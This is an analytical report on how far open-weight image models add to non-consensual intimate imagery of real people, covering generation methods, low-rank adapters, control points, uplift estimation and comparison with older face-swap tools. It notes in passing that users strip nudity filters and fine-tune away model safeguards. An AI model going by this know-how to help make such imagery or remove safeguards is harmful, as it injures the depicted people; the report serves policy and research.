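# How much open-weight image models add to non-consensual intimate imagery of real people

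## How intimate images of real people are made with AI, and what open weights change

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is nude or sexual imagery of a real, identifiable person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. It includes real photographs leaked by a former partner as well as images made or altered with software. This report covers only the software-made kind, which has spread quickly since 2022, when image generators good enough to imitate photography became free to download.

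The term's exact scope is unsettled. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, apply it only to images of adults, because sexual images of children are a separate legal category in which consent is irrelevant. Their definition also excludes a nude of an invented woman, but they note that existing guidance does not specify how close a likeness must be for a person to count as identifiable. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, include threats to make or share such images in their definition. They avoid "deepfake pornography" because, as activists have argued, "pornography" falsely implies consent.

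If someone wants to turn a colleague's social media photos into a sexual image, the tools they could use and who could stop them depend largely on where the model runs. An image model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run or modify it on their own hardware. The best-known families are Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in 2022, and Flux, which Black Forest Labs released in 2024. The operator of a closed service keeps the file on its own servers, and users can reach the model only through a website, an app or a programming interface.

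*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as open if its weights are widely available. The developer need not publish the code or training data, and may attach a licence that forbids certain uses.

Many commercial websites sell nudification, the conversion of a photo of a clothed person into a nude or sexual image, and these sites can run their own copy of an open-weight model instead of relying on a closed service. The site's operator could filter and log requests but makes money by fulfilling them, and the company that trained the model has no control over how the site handles them.

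### Four routes

Face swapping is the oldest AI method. The software puts the target's face onto an existing sexual image or video of somebody else. Early programs located landmarks on the face and warped one face onto the other, while later ones learn a representation of the face and adapt it to the lighting of the scene. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) reports that the older frameworks required substantial technical expertise and that a small number of skilled producers made most of the material. Apps now do the technical work. Face swapping predates the current open-weight generators, which matters for any estimate of what those generators added.

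A different technique, inpainting, replaces a selected region of a photo with newly generated content. Photo editors use it to remove strangers from holiday pictures. When someone uses it for nudification, the selected region is the clothing, and the face and background remain authentic. The user needs a single photo, a model that can produce nudity, and either a computer to run the model or a packaged service that runs it for them. Cui and colleagues report that SDXL, a widely used version of Stable Diffusion, needs 8 GB of graphics memory, which an ordinary gaming computer can provide.

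The person-specific model is made from a set of photos instead of a single one. Someone trains a small add-on file, called an adapter, that lets the base model reproduce a particular person's face and body in new scenes. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) puts the minimum at about 20 images, 24 GB of graphics memory and 15 minutes. The researchers generated no images themselves, for ethical reasons, so these figures are what makers advertise in model descriptions and hobbyist guides. Some of the most popular models used around 200 images. Once an adapter is finished, anyone who downloads it can generate any number of images of the person without having photos of them or doing any training.

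Instruction-based editing needs the least from the user, who supplies one photo and describes the desired change in a sentence. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model, built by Black Forest Labs. The software converts the photo into tokens, small numerical pieces of the picture, and appends them to the tokens of the image being generated, so that the model can use the original throughout. The model learns what to preserve and what to change from millions of pairs of related images. It needs no retraining for a new face, and an edit takes three to five seconds.

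Packaged services hide most of these differences. Ding and colleagues describe nudification apps where a non-technical user only has to upload a picture, such as one from a social media post, and gets a result within minutes. Users pay for the service instead of needing their own hardware and skill.

Current models can also animate a single reference photo into a short clip. Cui and colleagues collected material over 41 days in early 2026 from an anonymous message board where users request such images, and identified 24,105 items. Videos made up 34 per cent, most of them between five and eight seconds long. Wholly generated scenes made up about 56 per cent, and partly altered photos about 10 per cent. The split between these two categories is rough, because the researchers looked for partial alterations only among images that a general AI detector had classed as real. A wholly generated scene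 could also have been made with either a person-specific model or an editor.

Hardware still limits video generation somewhat, though opinions differ on how much. Cui and colleagues say one common open video model needs 24 GB of graphics memory, which they consider out of reach for many users. Hawkins and colleagues cite the same figure for training an adapter, but call the process widely accessible. Both can be right if a few people do the demanding work and share the results, as happens with adapters.

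### Why adapters are so small

A neural network does most of its work by multiplying lists of numbers by large matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the entries of those matrices and leaves the user with a new file as large as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method for language models, low-rank adaptation, which image hobbyists later took up. It freezes each original matrix W and learns only a correction to it:

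W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The product BA has the same shape as W, so it can be added to W. The rank r is far smaller than d or k. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a narrow task requires only a change simple enough to express as the product of two thin matrices, and their experiments supported the guess. B starts at zero, so an untrained adapter has no effect.

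The full matrix holds d × k numbers and the adapter holds r × (d + k). *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a width of 4,096 and a rank of 8 as typical values. W then contains 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers, while B and A together contain 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 1/256 as many. At two bytes per number, the adapter takes up about 131 kilobytes, compared with 34 megabytes for the matrix it modifies.

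Savings across a whole model can be even larger, because the maker may adapt only some of its matrices. Hu and colleagues cut the file for an adapted GPT-3, a language model, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Storing the base model and a hundred such files would take about 354 gigabytes, while a hundred full copies would take 35 terabytes. Image models are much smaller than GPT-3, but adapting them saves space in the same way. A user downloads the base model once and then needs only a small file for each additional person. A hosting site can store thousands of these files at little cost, and anyone can copy them elsewhere before a moderator deletes them.

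An adapter is useless without the weights it was trained to adjust, so this route depends on open models. Some closed developers let customers fine-tune their models, but only on the developer's servers and terms. An adapter can add a person's likeness, an artistic style, or sexual content in general, and users combine them. Mai and colleagues give the example of a general inpainting model used with an adapter for one individual. Neither is an NCII generator by itself, but the combination can work as one.

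### Where control sits

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) traces the supply chain for open video models, and image models follow much the same path. A developer trains a base model and publishes the weights on a hosting site, chiefly Hugging Face or Civitai. Adapter makers download the model, modify it and upload their versions, which others modify again. Services package some of these variants as apps, while users with more technical skill run the models themselves. Users may post the resulting images on social media, share them in private chats or keep them on their own computers.

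| Link in the chain | Closed service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can filter requests and outputs, keep logs, suspend accounts and update the model | Chooses the training data and safeguards before release; cannot recall copies afterwards |
| Hosting site | Has no weights to distribute | Can refuse or delete models and adapters, but not copies held elsewhere |
| Adapter maker | Needs the operator's permission | Needs nobody's permission |
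| Packaged service | Relies on access that the developer can cut off | Runs its own copy, but still needs web hosting and a way to take payment |
| User | Sends every request through the operator's servers | Can work offline and unobserved |
| Place of publication | Can remove the image | Can remove the image |

When OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in 2022, it kept the model behind its own interface, removed explicit pictures from the training data, blocked explicit requests and celebrity names, checked the outputs and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got the model to produce some nudity anyway, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make NCII of particular people. Only OpenAI held the logs, which makes the absence of evidence a little less reassuring. A few months later, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with a licence, a user agreement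 and a filter for explicit images. Anyone who had downloaded the model could switch the filter off, and the company had no practical way to enforce the licence.

Kapoor and colleagues call open release irreversible. A developer can ask hosting sites to stop distributing a model, but existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on. Some developers require contact details before a download. Mai and colleagues observe that this can record who obtained a model but doesn't constrain what that person does with it. Developers regain a little control when people run open models on a cloud company's computers, because the company knows which models its customers are using and could monitor that use on the developer's behalf.

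This kind of abuse can also be restricted outside the model. Ding and colleagues map 11 categories of technology that support it, including search engines, app stores, advertising platforms, cloud providers and payment processors. Restrictions at nearly all of these points affect packaged services, which have to attract customers and collect money. Someone who already has the weights and runs the model at home needs none of these technologies. If that person never publishes the image, none of the companies involved can notice it, although the law in some places now forbids making it.

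The left-hand column lists what the operator of a closed service can do, but operators do not always use these powers. Ding and colleagues report that users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced thousands of sexualised images of real people with a closed model.

### Why editing from a single photo matters

Until recently, users generally had to train a model on a person's photos to depict that person in a new scene. Closed services seldom allowed this, so users relied on open weights. Instruction-based editors remove the training step, so no one has to make an adapter for each victim, and hosting sites have no file bearing the victim's name to find and delete. The number of person-specific models on public sites could therefore fall while the number of images rises.

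Open editors have also become smaller and better. Batifol and colleagues described one with 12 billion parameters in June 2025. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), announced in October, has 5.6 billion parameters, accepts up to ten reference images and comes with a base version for further training. In September, Alibaba's Qwen team openly released a model that both generates and edits images, as TechNode reported in *Alibaba's Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing* (2026).

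Adapters are still useful. In *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026) tested several ways of keeping a person recognisable, using about 300 subjects. They found that likeness still degrades over repeated edits and in pictures with several people. Their employer, Phota Labs, sells a remedy for this problem, so it has an interest in the finding. Their account of simple edits suggests that this loss of likeness is a weak protection, because a local change to a photo typically keeps most of the existing facial structure.

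The same benchmark shows that leading closed models from OpenAI, Google and others can now take a person's likeness directly from reference images, so they can do much of what once required an adapter. Someone with one photo of a colleague could try either kind of model, and the main difference is in the safeguards. The operator of a closed model can block the request and the account, while the developer of an open model has to build refusals into the weights, as Black Forest Labs tried to do when it trained FLUX.1 Kontext against producing NCII. Kapoor and colleagues warn that users of open models can remove such safeguards by further training. An editing model without its safeguards can endanger more people than a person-specific adapter, because it works on a photo of anyone.

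## What marginal uplift means and how it could be estimated

Someone who cannot get a sexual image of a colleague from one tool may get it from another. Knowing that people use open-weight models for NCII is therefore not enough to determine how much of the abuse depends on them. Kapoor and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the additional misuse that society faces because of open models, compared with closed models or older technology. Marginal risk in this sense can be large.

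Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing marginal uplift, adapted from threat modelling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system and how. The analyst names the threat and the people behind it, then describes the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to that risk, judges how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and states the assumptions behind the assessment. Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases, NCII and the automated search for exploitable flaws in software.

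| Step | NCII | Automated search for software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Individuals and online groups make sexual images of people they know and of public figures | Attackers, from lone hackers to states, automate the search for flaws |
| Existing risk | People already used Photoshop and face swapping; one bot produced over 100,000 images of women | Attackers already had automated testing tools |
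| Existing defences | Platforms can remove images, and a nonprofit coordinates removals between them, but the software has spread widely | Organisations layer their defences, search their own code and reward outsiders who report flaws |
| Evidence of marginal risk | Makers produced vast numbers of images in two years, some with models tuned to one person; safeguards on open models are easy to bypass | No known case of successful malicious use |
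| Ease of defence | Nobody can stop the spread of models that run on a phone or laptop; sites can act against tailored models and finished images | Defenders have better access to their own systems and can use AI themselves |
| Assumptions | Misuse of released models will continue, partly on small or encrypted platforms | Defenders will keep their advantage and keep investing |

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (February 2024) judged the marginal risk of open models considerable for NCII and low for finding software flaws. This is partly because the operator of a closed service can recognise a request to undress the woman in a photo much more easily than it can tell an attacker looking for software flaws from a company testing its own product. Defenders can also use a flaw-finding tool to repair their systems, whereas a better image generator doesn't help protect the people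 it depicts.

The low rating for software flaws is out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI agents that find previously unknown flaws, an ability that both attackers and defenders can use. The NCII rating has held up better, but "considerable" doesn't quantify the uplift. The evidence behind it shows that people used open models heavily and that these models made some things easier than Photoshop did, but not how many of the same people would have made NCII without them.

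Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete, including the one on NCII. They add that this doesn't mean the six studies are wrong, only that they can't establish marginal risk on their own. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare open models with what people could already use.

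### Harm with open weights minus harm without them

Marginal uplift is the difference between two amounts of harm:

uplift = harm with open-weight models − harm without them

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that "uplift" most commonly refers to a change in human capability or performance that results from access to AI. That definition is too narrow for NCII because it leaves out whether people use the capability. A new tool could enable millions of people to make a convincing fake of a colleague, but if only a few thousand ever did so, the harm would depend on those few thousand.

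A rough way to divide up the harm is to multiply five terms:

harm = people who try × attempts per person × success rate × spread × severity

The success rate is the share of attempts that give the maker a usable image. Spread is the number of people who see each image, including the maker, so an image nobody posts still has a spread of one. Severity is the average harm per viewer. The last two terms are crude, because a blackmailer may do great damage with an image nobody else sees, and one viewing by an employer can do more harm than a thousand by strangers. Still, the formula helps show where open weights could make a difference.

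Open-weight image models could increase the number of people who try to make this imagery, because users can work unobserved and packaged apps reach people who would never install a model themselves. Each person could also make more attempts, because another try costs little on their own hardware and no operator imposes a daily limit.

The effect on the success rate is easier to see, because a model without safeguards doesn't block requests. But a closed model may produce a better picture when its filters fail.

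Spread depends less on the model. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, notes that part of the risk from harmful content depends on how well platforms and distributors can stop it circulating. Open-weight models could still affect spread indirectly if people use them to make more images than moderators can handle. They could also affect severity if the images become more realistic, or if more of the people shown are private individuals whose families and colleagues will recognise them.

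Because the terms multiply, moderate changes in several of them can produce a large change in harm. If open weights raised the number of people who try by half and doubled the success rate, harm would triple, but a study of the success rate alone would find only a doubling.

### Three baselines

The formula needs a description of the world without open weights, and there are at least three reasonable candidates.

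One possible baseline is a world with only older tools, such as Photoshop and face-swapping programs. Comparing the present with that world shows the effect of image generators as a whole. It can't isolate the effect of open weights, because closed generators arrived in the same years and would be missing from that world too.

Isolating the effect of openness means comparing the present with a hypothetical world where image generators are just as capable but available only as closed services. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that such a world would be safe, since users also get around the safeguards of closed models. People who now use open models would presumably try closed ones, and some operators might make only weak efforts to stop them, as the Grok case suggests. Anyone estimating uplift against this baseline has to guess how well operators would prevent misuse.

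For a developer deciding whether to release a finished model openly, the relevant quantity is the harm that one more open model would add. Open models already released by other developers will stay in circulation whatever it decides, so the added harm could be close to zero even if open weights as a whole have caused a great deal of harm.

In its 2024 report on open-weight models, NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater than the risk from closed models, from other technologies, and from weights already in circulation. The agency explains that the last comparison matters mainly for policies that would restrict the release of weights, because such policies work best on models that have not yet been released. But a rule requiring platforms to take down images could be worthwhile regardless of how much risk the next model adds.

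NTIA's test fits image generators badly in one respect. The agency was writing about large general-purpose models, and it included models with fewer than 10 billion parameters in the baseline, along with search engines. FLUX 3 Image Klein has 5.6 billion parameters, so it would count as part of that baseline.

Another open model may add to misuse even after the first is out. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examine a similar argument from AI companies, some of which reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor has released an equally capable model with weaker ones. Total misuse would stay the same only if bad actors knew about the competitor's model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

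All three could fail for NCII. A famous developer's release may reach people who had never heard of the older models. Someone who finds a new editor easy to use may not have the patience to train an adapter instead. And people who make NCII already combine models and adapters.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that a comparison on the day of release doesn't settle how much harm will follow, because others can fine-tune the model later. This is especially relevant to image generators, because a base model has no adapters on its first day, and a test that day would miss the harm that later adapters make possible.

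### Why a share of images is not uplift

As an invented example, suppose investigators collect 10,000 NCII images and establish that makers used open-weight models for 4,300 of them. If the makers would have produced a fifth of those 4,300 in some other way, the uplift is the remaining 3,440 images. If they would have produced four fifths in some other way, the uplift is 860.

uplift in images = images made with open models × (1 − share that makers would have produced anyway)

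The investigators would report a share of 43 per cent in both cases, although the uplift in one is four times that in the other. Researchers can try to measure the share by tracing images back to the models that made them, but they can't tell from the images what the makers would have done if those models had not existed.

The same example can show what a single release adds. Suppose 1,000 of the 4,300 images came from the newest open model, and its users would have made 900 of them with an older open model if the developer had kept the new one closed. The release then added 100 images. This is compatible with an uplift of 3,440 for open weights as a whole, because that figure assumes the older open models were unavailable too.

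Even the formula for images is a simplification. If the substitute is a clumsy face swap that convinces nobody, preventing the open-model image would reduce the harm without reducing the number of images. Uplift could also exceed 4,300, because some people may have started with a free open model and moved on to a paid closed one, in which case some of the other 57 per cent of images also depend on open weights. Nor does the number of images measure how many people are depicted, since 860 images could show 860 people or eight.

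### What an ideal study would need

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends describing a trial by its AI system, outcome, population and counterfactual. In an ideal trial for NCII, researchers would randomly assign many similar towns to two groups. Residents of one group would have access to open-weight image models, while residents of the other would have only closed services and older tools. The researchers would compare the number of people depicted and the harm they suffered in each group. They would need to follow both groups for months, because someone who loses one tool may take a while to find another.

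Nobody can run this trial, because no town could keep the weights out. An ethics board would also be very unlikely to approve supplying the tools to one group and counting the people it harmed, most of whom would never have agreed to take part. A smaller trial with individual makers would face the same objection. It would also require participants to make images that are illegal in some places, and researchers to keep them as data.

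A lawful experiment could still measure part of the success rate. Adults could consent to the use of their photos, and volunteers could use either open or closed tools to try to show those adults, fully clothed, in new scenes. The researchers would record how long this took with each type of tool and how recognisable the adults were.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting similar experiments in biology and chemistry, notes that participants assigned to work without AI may still encounter it through search engines, use commercial tools after hours or share information with the other group. In a trial of image tools, volunteers assigned to closed services could likewise download an open model at home. Payment and other incentives can also change performance dramatically.

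*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues against designing uplift studies around a statistical test. Its researchers ran volunteers through a trial protocol and concluded that a detailed description of how AI changed people's behaviour was more useful than a yes-or-no result. For example, some volunteers became confused when the AI invented details about the laboratory equipment. For NCII, this kind of close observation could identify which steps stop a beginner, but not how many people try when they are not being observed, which may be the most important term in the estimate.

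Most of the available evidence is therefore observational, and even that is difficult to gather. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) explains that researchers struggle to follow the spread, use and effects of open models because people use them in so many separate places.

Incident records and surveys come closest to measuring harm to people. Comparing them over time can show whether harm rose after 2022, but a rise could not be attributed to open models alone, because reporting habits, laws and closed services changed in the same period. Counts of person-specific models on hosting sites measure supply, and tracing images back to the models that made them gives the share that came from open models. Audits of nudification services can show how easily customers get the images they want and sometimes which model the service uses. None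 of these methods shows what the people who made the images would have done without open models.

Natural experiments offer some evidence of marginal uplift. When a hosting site bans a type of model, or a developer filters sexual images out of the training data, researchers can look for signs that people making this imagery gave up or switched to other tools. Casper and colleagues discuss staged release as a way for developers to watch for unexpected uses before publishing a model's weights. It could also let researchers compare misuse before and after publication.

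However, many other open models are available during all of these events. If makers switch to one of them after a ban, researchers learn something about the uplift from one model or site, but much less about what would happen if only closed services existed.

### When the baseline keeps moving

Comparing each release with the models already available can hide a large cumulative increase in harm. If ten hypothetical releases each raised harm by 5 per cent over the level before it, every developer could truthfully describe its own contribution as small, but harm would rise by 63 per cent in total. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns more generally that increases that seem acceptable one at a time can compound into a substantial one.

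*Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a 2025 report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Meta, calls this "risk creep". Williams and colleagues add that the least responsible developer sets the standard for everyone, since its release becomes the baseline for the rest. A LessWrong blog post, *marginal risk is bs*, argues that a developer can shrink each margin by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace, and that if ten companies each add 1 per cent in a month, the total rises by about 10 per cent.

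These sources are mostly about language models and catastrophes, and not every argument in them carries over to NCII. One commenter replied to the blog post that most of the added danger comes from the first developer. In their example, three developers race to build an AI that could kill everyone, and removing one of them lowers the chance of disaster only from about 89 to 86 per cent. The argument works there because a second catastrophe would hardly add to the harm. With NCII, each new victim is a separate harm, so a tenth model that leads more people to make such images adds to the total, however much harm the first nine did. The commenter's conclusion could still be right for NCII if the first good open generator attracted nearly everyone who was ever going to try.

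The Frontier Model Forum sees several problems with one possible remedy, which is to fix the baseline at a past date, say 2022, and measure every release against it. A developer that holds to a fixed standard may fall behind competitors that don't, and may be unable to keep it up without industry-wide rules. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, which a fixed baseline can't reflect. For image models, a fixed baseline could also overstate the benefit of withholding a release. A 2026 model might far exceed a 2022 baseline merely because it matches what people can already download, and withholding it would then prevent very little.

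Developers could report both comparisons. A 2025 workshop paper, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they used. It recommends that developers state their baseline, disclose more about the factors behind the risk and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Such disclosure would make the accumulation of risk visible, but wouldn't by itself oblige anyone to stop it.

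NTIA relies on marginal risk throughout its analysis, but it rejects the inference that releasing an unsafe model is wise because others have already released theirs. Courts may reject it too. Williams and colleagues use the analogy of a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough. Each company could argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure at its mine, yet some courts would hold all of them liable. Williams and colleagues mention NCII as a case where several models might contribute to one person's harm in the same way, but they leave the legal analysis open.

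Specifying who is deciding what resolves much of the disagreement. A developer deciding whether to release one model should compare it with the models already available, because withholding it wouldn't remove them. A legislature or hosting site that sets a rule for all future models is choosing between two sequences of releases, so it should compare the harm after ten releases under the rule with the harm after ten releases without it. That difference can be large even when each release adds little harm.

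## Comparison with older tools: Photoshop, face swaps and the change after 2022

People made fake nudes of real women long before Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) traces the practice back to darkroom composite photographs. Comparing the years before and after the release requires knowing what these older methods could do.

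### What people could make before August 2022

Someone with one suitable photo of a woman could use Photoshop to put her face on another woman's body. Kamachee and colleagues note that this took considerable time and experience.

Face-swapping software spread from December 2017, when a Reddit community began sharing programs and celebrity videos. The software had to learn the target's face from many pictures. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study of the largest open site for sexual deepfakes, found that experienced members recommended 3,000 to 15,000 face images per person. Films and interviews supply that many pictures of an actress, but few private individuals have so many online. Makers also needed a good graphics card and patience with complicated software. Even skilled makers struggled when a face was turned away or partly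 hidden. Han and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which novices produced face swaps fairly easily, but with poor realism.

DeepNude, a program that went on sale in June 2019, required no skill and only one photo. It turned a picture of a clothed woman into a nude in about half a minute, with very uneven results. Its maker withdrew it within days of the first press reports, but copies kept circulating. In 2020 the deepfake-tracking company Sensity reported on a Telegram bot that offered the same kind of conversion to anyone who sent it a photo. Kapoor and colleagues list this bot, with over 100,000 images of women, as an existing risk.

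In 2020, the bot's users could already target any woman with one photo and no technical skill, though Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) dates that ability to 2023. But users in 2020 couldn't count on a realistic picture or place the person in a new scene. Kamachee and colleagues describe the image generators of that period as unstable and their output as often easy to distinguish from photographs.

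Stable Diffusion could produce photorealistic pictures of almost any scene. In September 2022, researchers published DreamBooth, a method for training such a model to reproduce a particular face using three to five photos. According to Kamachee and colleagues, people at first mostly used the new models to depict celebrities, and private individuals became common targets once others had built easier software around the models.

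| Method | Photos of the person | Skill | Time | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual editing | One can be enough | High | Long, depending on the job | Depends on the editor |
| Face-swap video, from 2017 | Thousands recommended | High | Hours or days of computing, plus collecting the images | Good in simple shots, poor when the face is turned or hidden |
| DeepNude and the Telegram bot, 2019–2020 | One | None | Minutes at most | Uneven |
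| Open-weight generators, from August 2022 | One for inpainting, several for a person-specific model | Some to run the model, none to use a packaged service | Minutes once the model is set up | Often photorealistic |

Much of the older software was open too. Most makers on MrDeepFakes used one of two face-swapping programs, both free and open source. Han and colleagues found links on the forum to 141 code repositories, 60 of which accompanied academic papers. Some developers added nudity filters, but forum members removed them. Seven of the nine modified copies of one popular tool bypassed its filter. When Google banned deepfake training on its cloud notebook service in May 2022, members soon shared workarounds, although the ban made the work harder for people without their own hardware. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) still lists open-source face-swapping models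 among the main tools for NCII, alongside nearly 200 nudification programs.

Comparing the years before and after August 2022 therefore shows, at best, the effect of adding better open tools to worse ones, not what would have happened if all the tools had been closed.

### Who made the material on MrDeepFakes

Reddit banned the original face-swapping community in February 2018, about two months after it became widely known. MrDeepFakes opened eight days later. Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Studying the Online Deepfake Community*, collected the text of the site's forum up to August 2021. Of the threads requesting a deepfake, 98.5 per cent were for sexual material. Members had shared or discussed collections of face images for 455 people, 69 per cent of them women. Paid requests had been rare on Reddit, at about seven a month, but MrDeepFakes received 70 in August 2021.

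Han and colleagues returned to the site in late 2023 and counted 42,986 videos of about 3,800 people. Of the 1,942 people who appeared most often, 95 per cent were women, mainly actors and musicians. The site's rules allowed only celebrities, but 14 per cent of this group had far fewer online followers than the rules required, and 29 people had no online presence that the researchers could find.

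About 1,880 users had uploaded videos, and 657 of them accounted for over 95 per cent of the total. Other members could pay for a custom video. Prices in the 58 posts that mentioned one averaged $87.50 and ranged from $1 to $1,500. One buyer, who had apparently ordered a video of their partner, reported supplying a few photos and receiving the video within a week.

A person with no technical skill could buy what they couldn't make if they were willing to pay a stranger and tell them whom they wanted to see. Nudification services later charged as little as $1.99 for a credit. A single still image is a different product from a custom video, so the two prices aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that automated services opened the market to people who would never have spent $87.50 or negotiated with a seller.

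The site's growth is hard to credit to Stable Diffusion because it began more than a year before the model's release. Han and colleagues found that video uploads, paid requests and Google searches for sexual deepfakes had all been rising since early 2021. Timmerman and colleagues found that forum conversation, by contrast, held steady at 550 to 953 posts a month from the start of 2020 to August 2021. By late 2023, only 82 of the forum's 8,198 threads were in its section on Stable Diffusion.

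MrDeepFakes was mainly a video site, and the early Stable Diffusion models produced still images. Only 12 of the 742 request threads that Timmerman and colleagues counted asked for images, so most members had little reason to change tools. People who wanted stills probably went elsewhere. The site is good evidence that a market for celebrity videos would have existed without open-weight generators, but it provides very little evidence about how many still images those generators added.

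MrDeepFakes closed on 5 May 2025, saying that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate imagery, including AI-generated images. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro examined three other sites that host such material. They used activity in each site's other sexual content to estimate how much fake material people would have posted without the bill and the closure. Actual activity stayed at or above the estimate on all three sites. On one site, the increase had begun earlier, so the closure can't explain all of it.

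That site's section for fakes had 12,151 contributors over its lifetime, more than six times the number who had uploaded videos to MrDeepFakes by late 2023. The two MrDeepFakes studies therefore describe one well-documented part of a larger trade. The closure removed a place to share videos but not the software for making them, so what happened afterward doesn't show what people would do without a particular model.

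### The two figures behind the reported surge

Most claims of a surge after 2022 rest on two company reports from late 2023. The better documented is *A Revealing Picture* (Lakatos, 2023), published by Graphika, a firm that maps online communities. It identified 34 providers of "undressing" images whose websites received over 24 million unique visitors in September 2023, according to estimates from the web traffic firm Similarweb.

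Lakatos gives no visitor count for an earlier month, so this figure shows that the services were popular in 2023 but not how quickly they had grown. Murphy (2023), in *‘Nudify’ apps that use AI to undress women in photos are soaring*, reported the figure as 24 million people. The number of people could be lower, because traffic firms may count someone twice if they visit on both a phone and a laptop. A visit also does not mean that the visitor made an image.

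Lakatos measured growth separately, using the media-monitoring service Meltwater to count posts and comments on Reddit and X that contained referral links to the 34 websites or to 52 Telegram channels. There were 1,280 in 2022 and more than 32,100 in 2023 up to the time of the count, an increase of 2,408 per cent.

The link count measures advertising. All the services gave users free credits when someone followed their link, and many of the accounts posting links showed signs of automation. A few operators could multiply the count by flooding Reddit with links, even if the number of images stayed the same.

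The comparison between the two years has other weaknesses, which could make the growth look too large or too small. If Lakatos drew up the list of providers in 2023, it would leave out services that were active in 2022 but had since closed, which would exaggerate the growth. But the 2022 count includes four months after Stable Diffusion's release, so the rise from the period before the release could be steeper than 2,408 per cent.

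Lakatos names increasingly capable and accessible open-source image models as the "primary driver" of the industry's growth. This is plausible because these models let many small providers produce realistic images cheaply on their own servers. But Lakatos offers it as an assessment, and the report doesn't show which models the 34 providers ran or when they adopted them.

The Graphika report is one of seven misuse studies that Kapoor and colleagues reviewed. They concluded that it doesn't compare open models with closed ones or with older technology such as Photoshop, and that it doesn't describe the risk from existing face-swapping tools. They still credit it with showing that open models drove the increase in use, which seems too generous because the report asserts this link without testing it.

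The second figure comes from ActiveFence, a company that sells online safety services and is now called Alice. Kamachee and colleagues quote it as finding that the number of forum threads about creating NCII of private individuals rose by 400 per cent between 2022 and 2023. The public summary of Alice's *The GenAI Surge in NCII Production* (2023) doesn't identify the forums or give the number of threads. The rise could have been from 20 threads to 100 or from 20,000 to 100,000, which would have very different implications for the number of victims.

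*'Undress anybody' AI puts A-list deepfakes in adult films*, a tabloid story about the report, puts activity on forums for such material 87 per cent higher between February and August 2023 than in the same months of 2022. If the 400 per cent figure covers the same months, its starting point falls almost entirely before Stable Diffusion's release, which would make it a cleaner comparison than Graphika's. A later summary by ActiveFence reports a 360 per cent rise in dark-web discussion of creating AI-generated NCII of women. The three figures measure different things, so they don't confirm one another. ActiveFence also sells protection against the problem it was measuring, which is a reason to want the underlying counts.

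### What else changed at the same time

Better closed models probably don't explain the growth. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 four months before Stable Diffusion, but its safeguards apparently kept people from using it for NCII on a large scale. The publicity around it may still have led some people to look for less restricted image generators.

Face swapping also improved. By late 2023, 17 of the 141 repositories that Han and colleagues examined held tools designed to work with few photos, and some of their developers claimed that one was enough. The results were good in simple videos but poor in complicated ones. Some of the growth after 2022 may therefore have come from better face-swapping tools, which would have been available even if nobody had released an open-weight image generator.

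Press coverage may also have brought in customers. One MrDeepFakes member credited the media with attracting 100,000 people to the early community, and others wanted to seek more coverage for that reason. The member had no obvious way of knowing the number, but it is reasonable to think that even critical news stories lead some readers to the tools. Lakatos found that people who asked in comments where to find an app they had read about could receive many referral links in reply.

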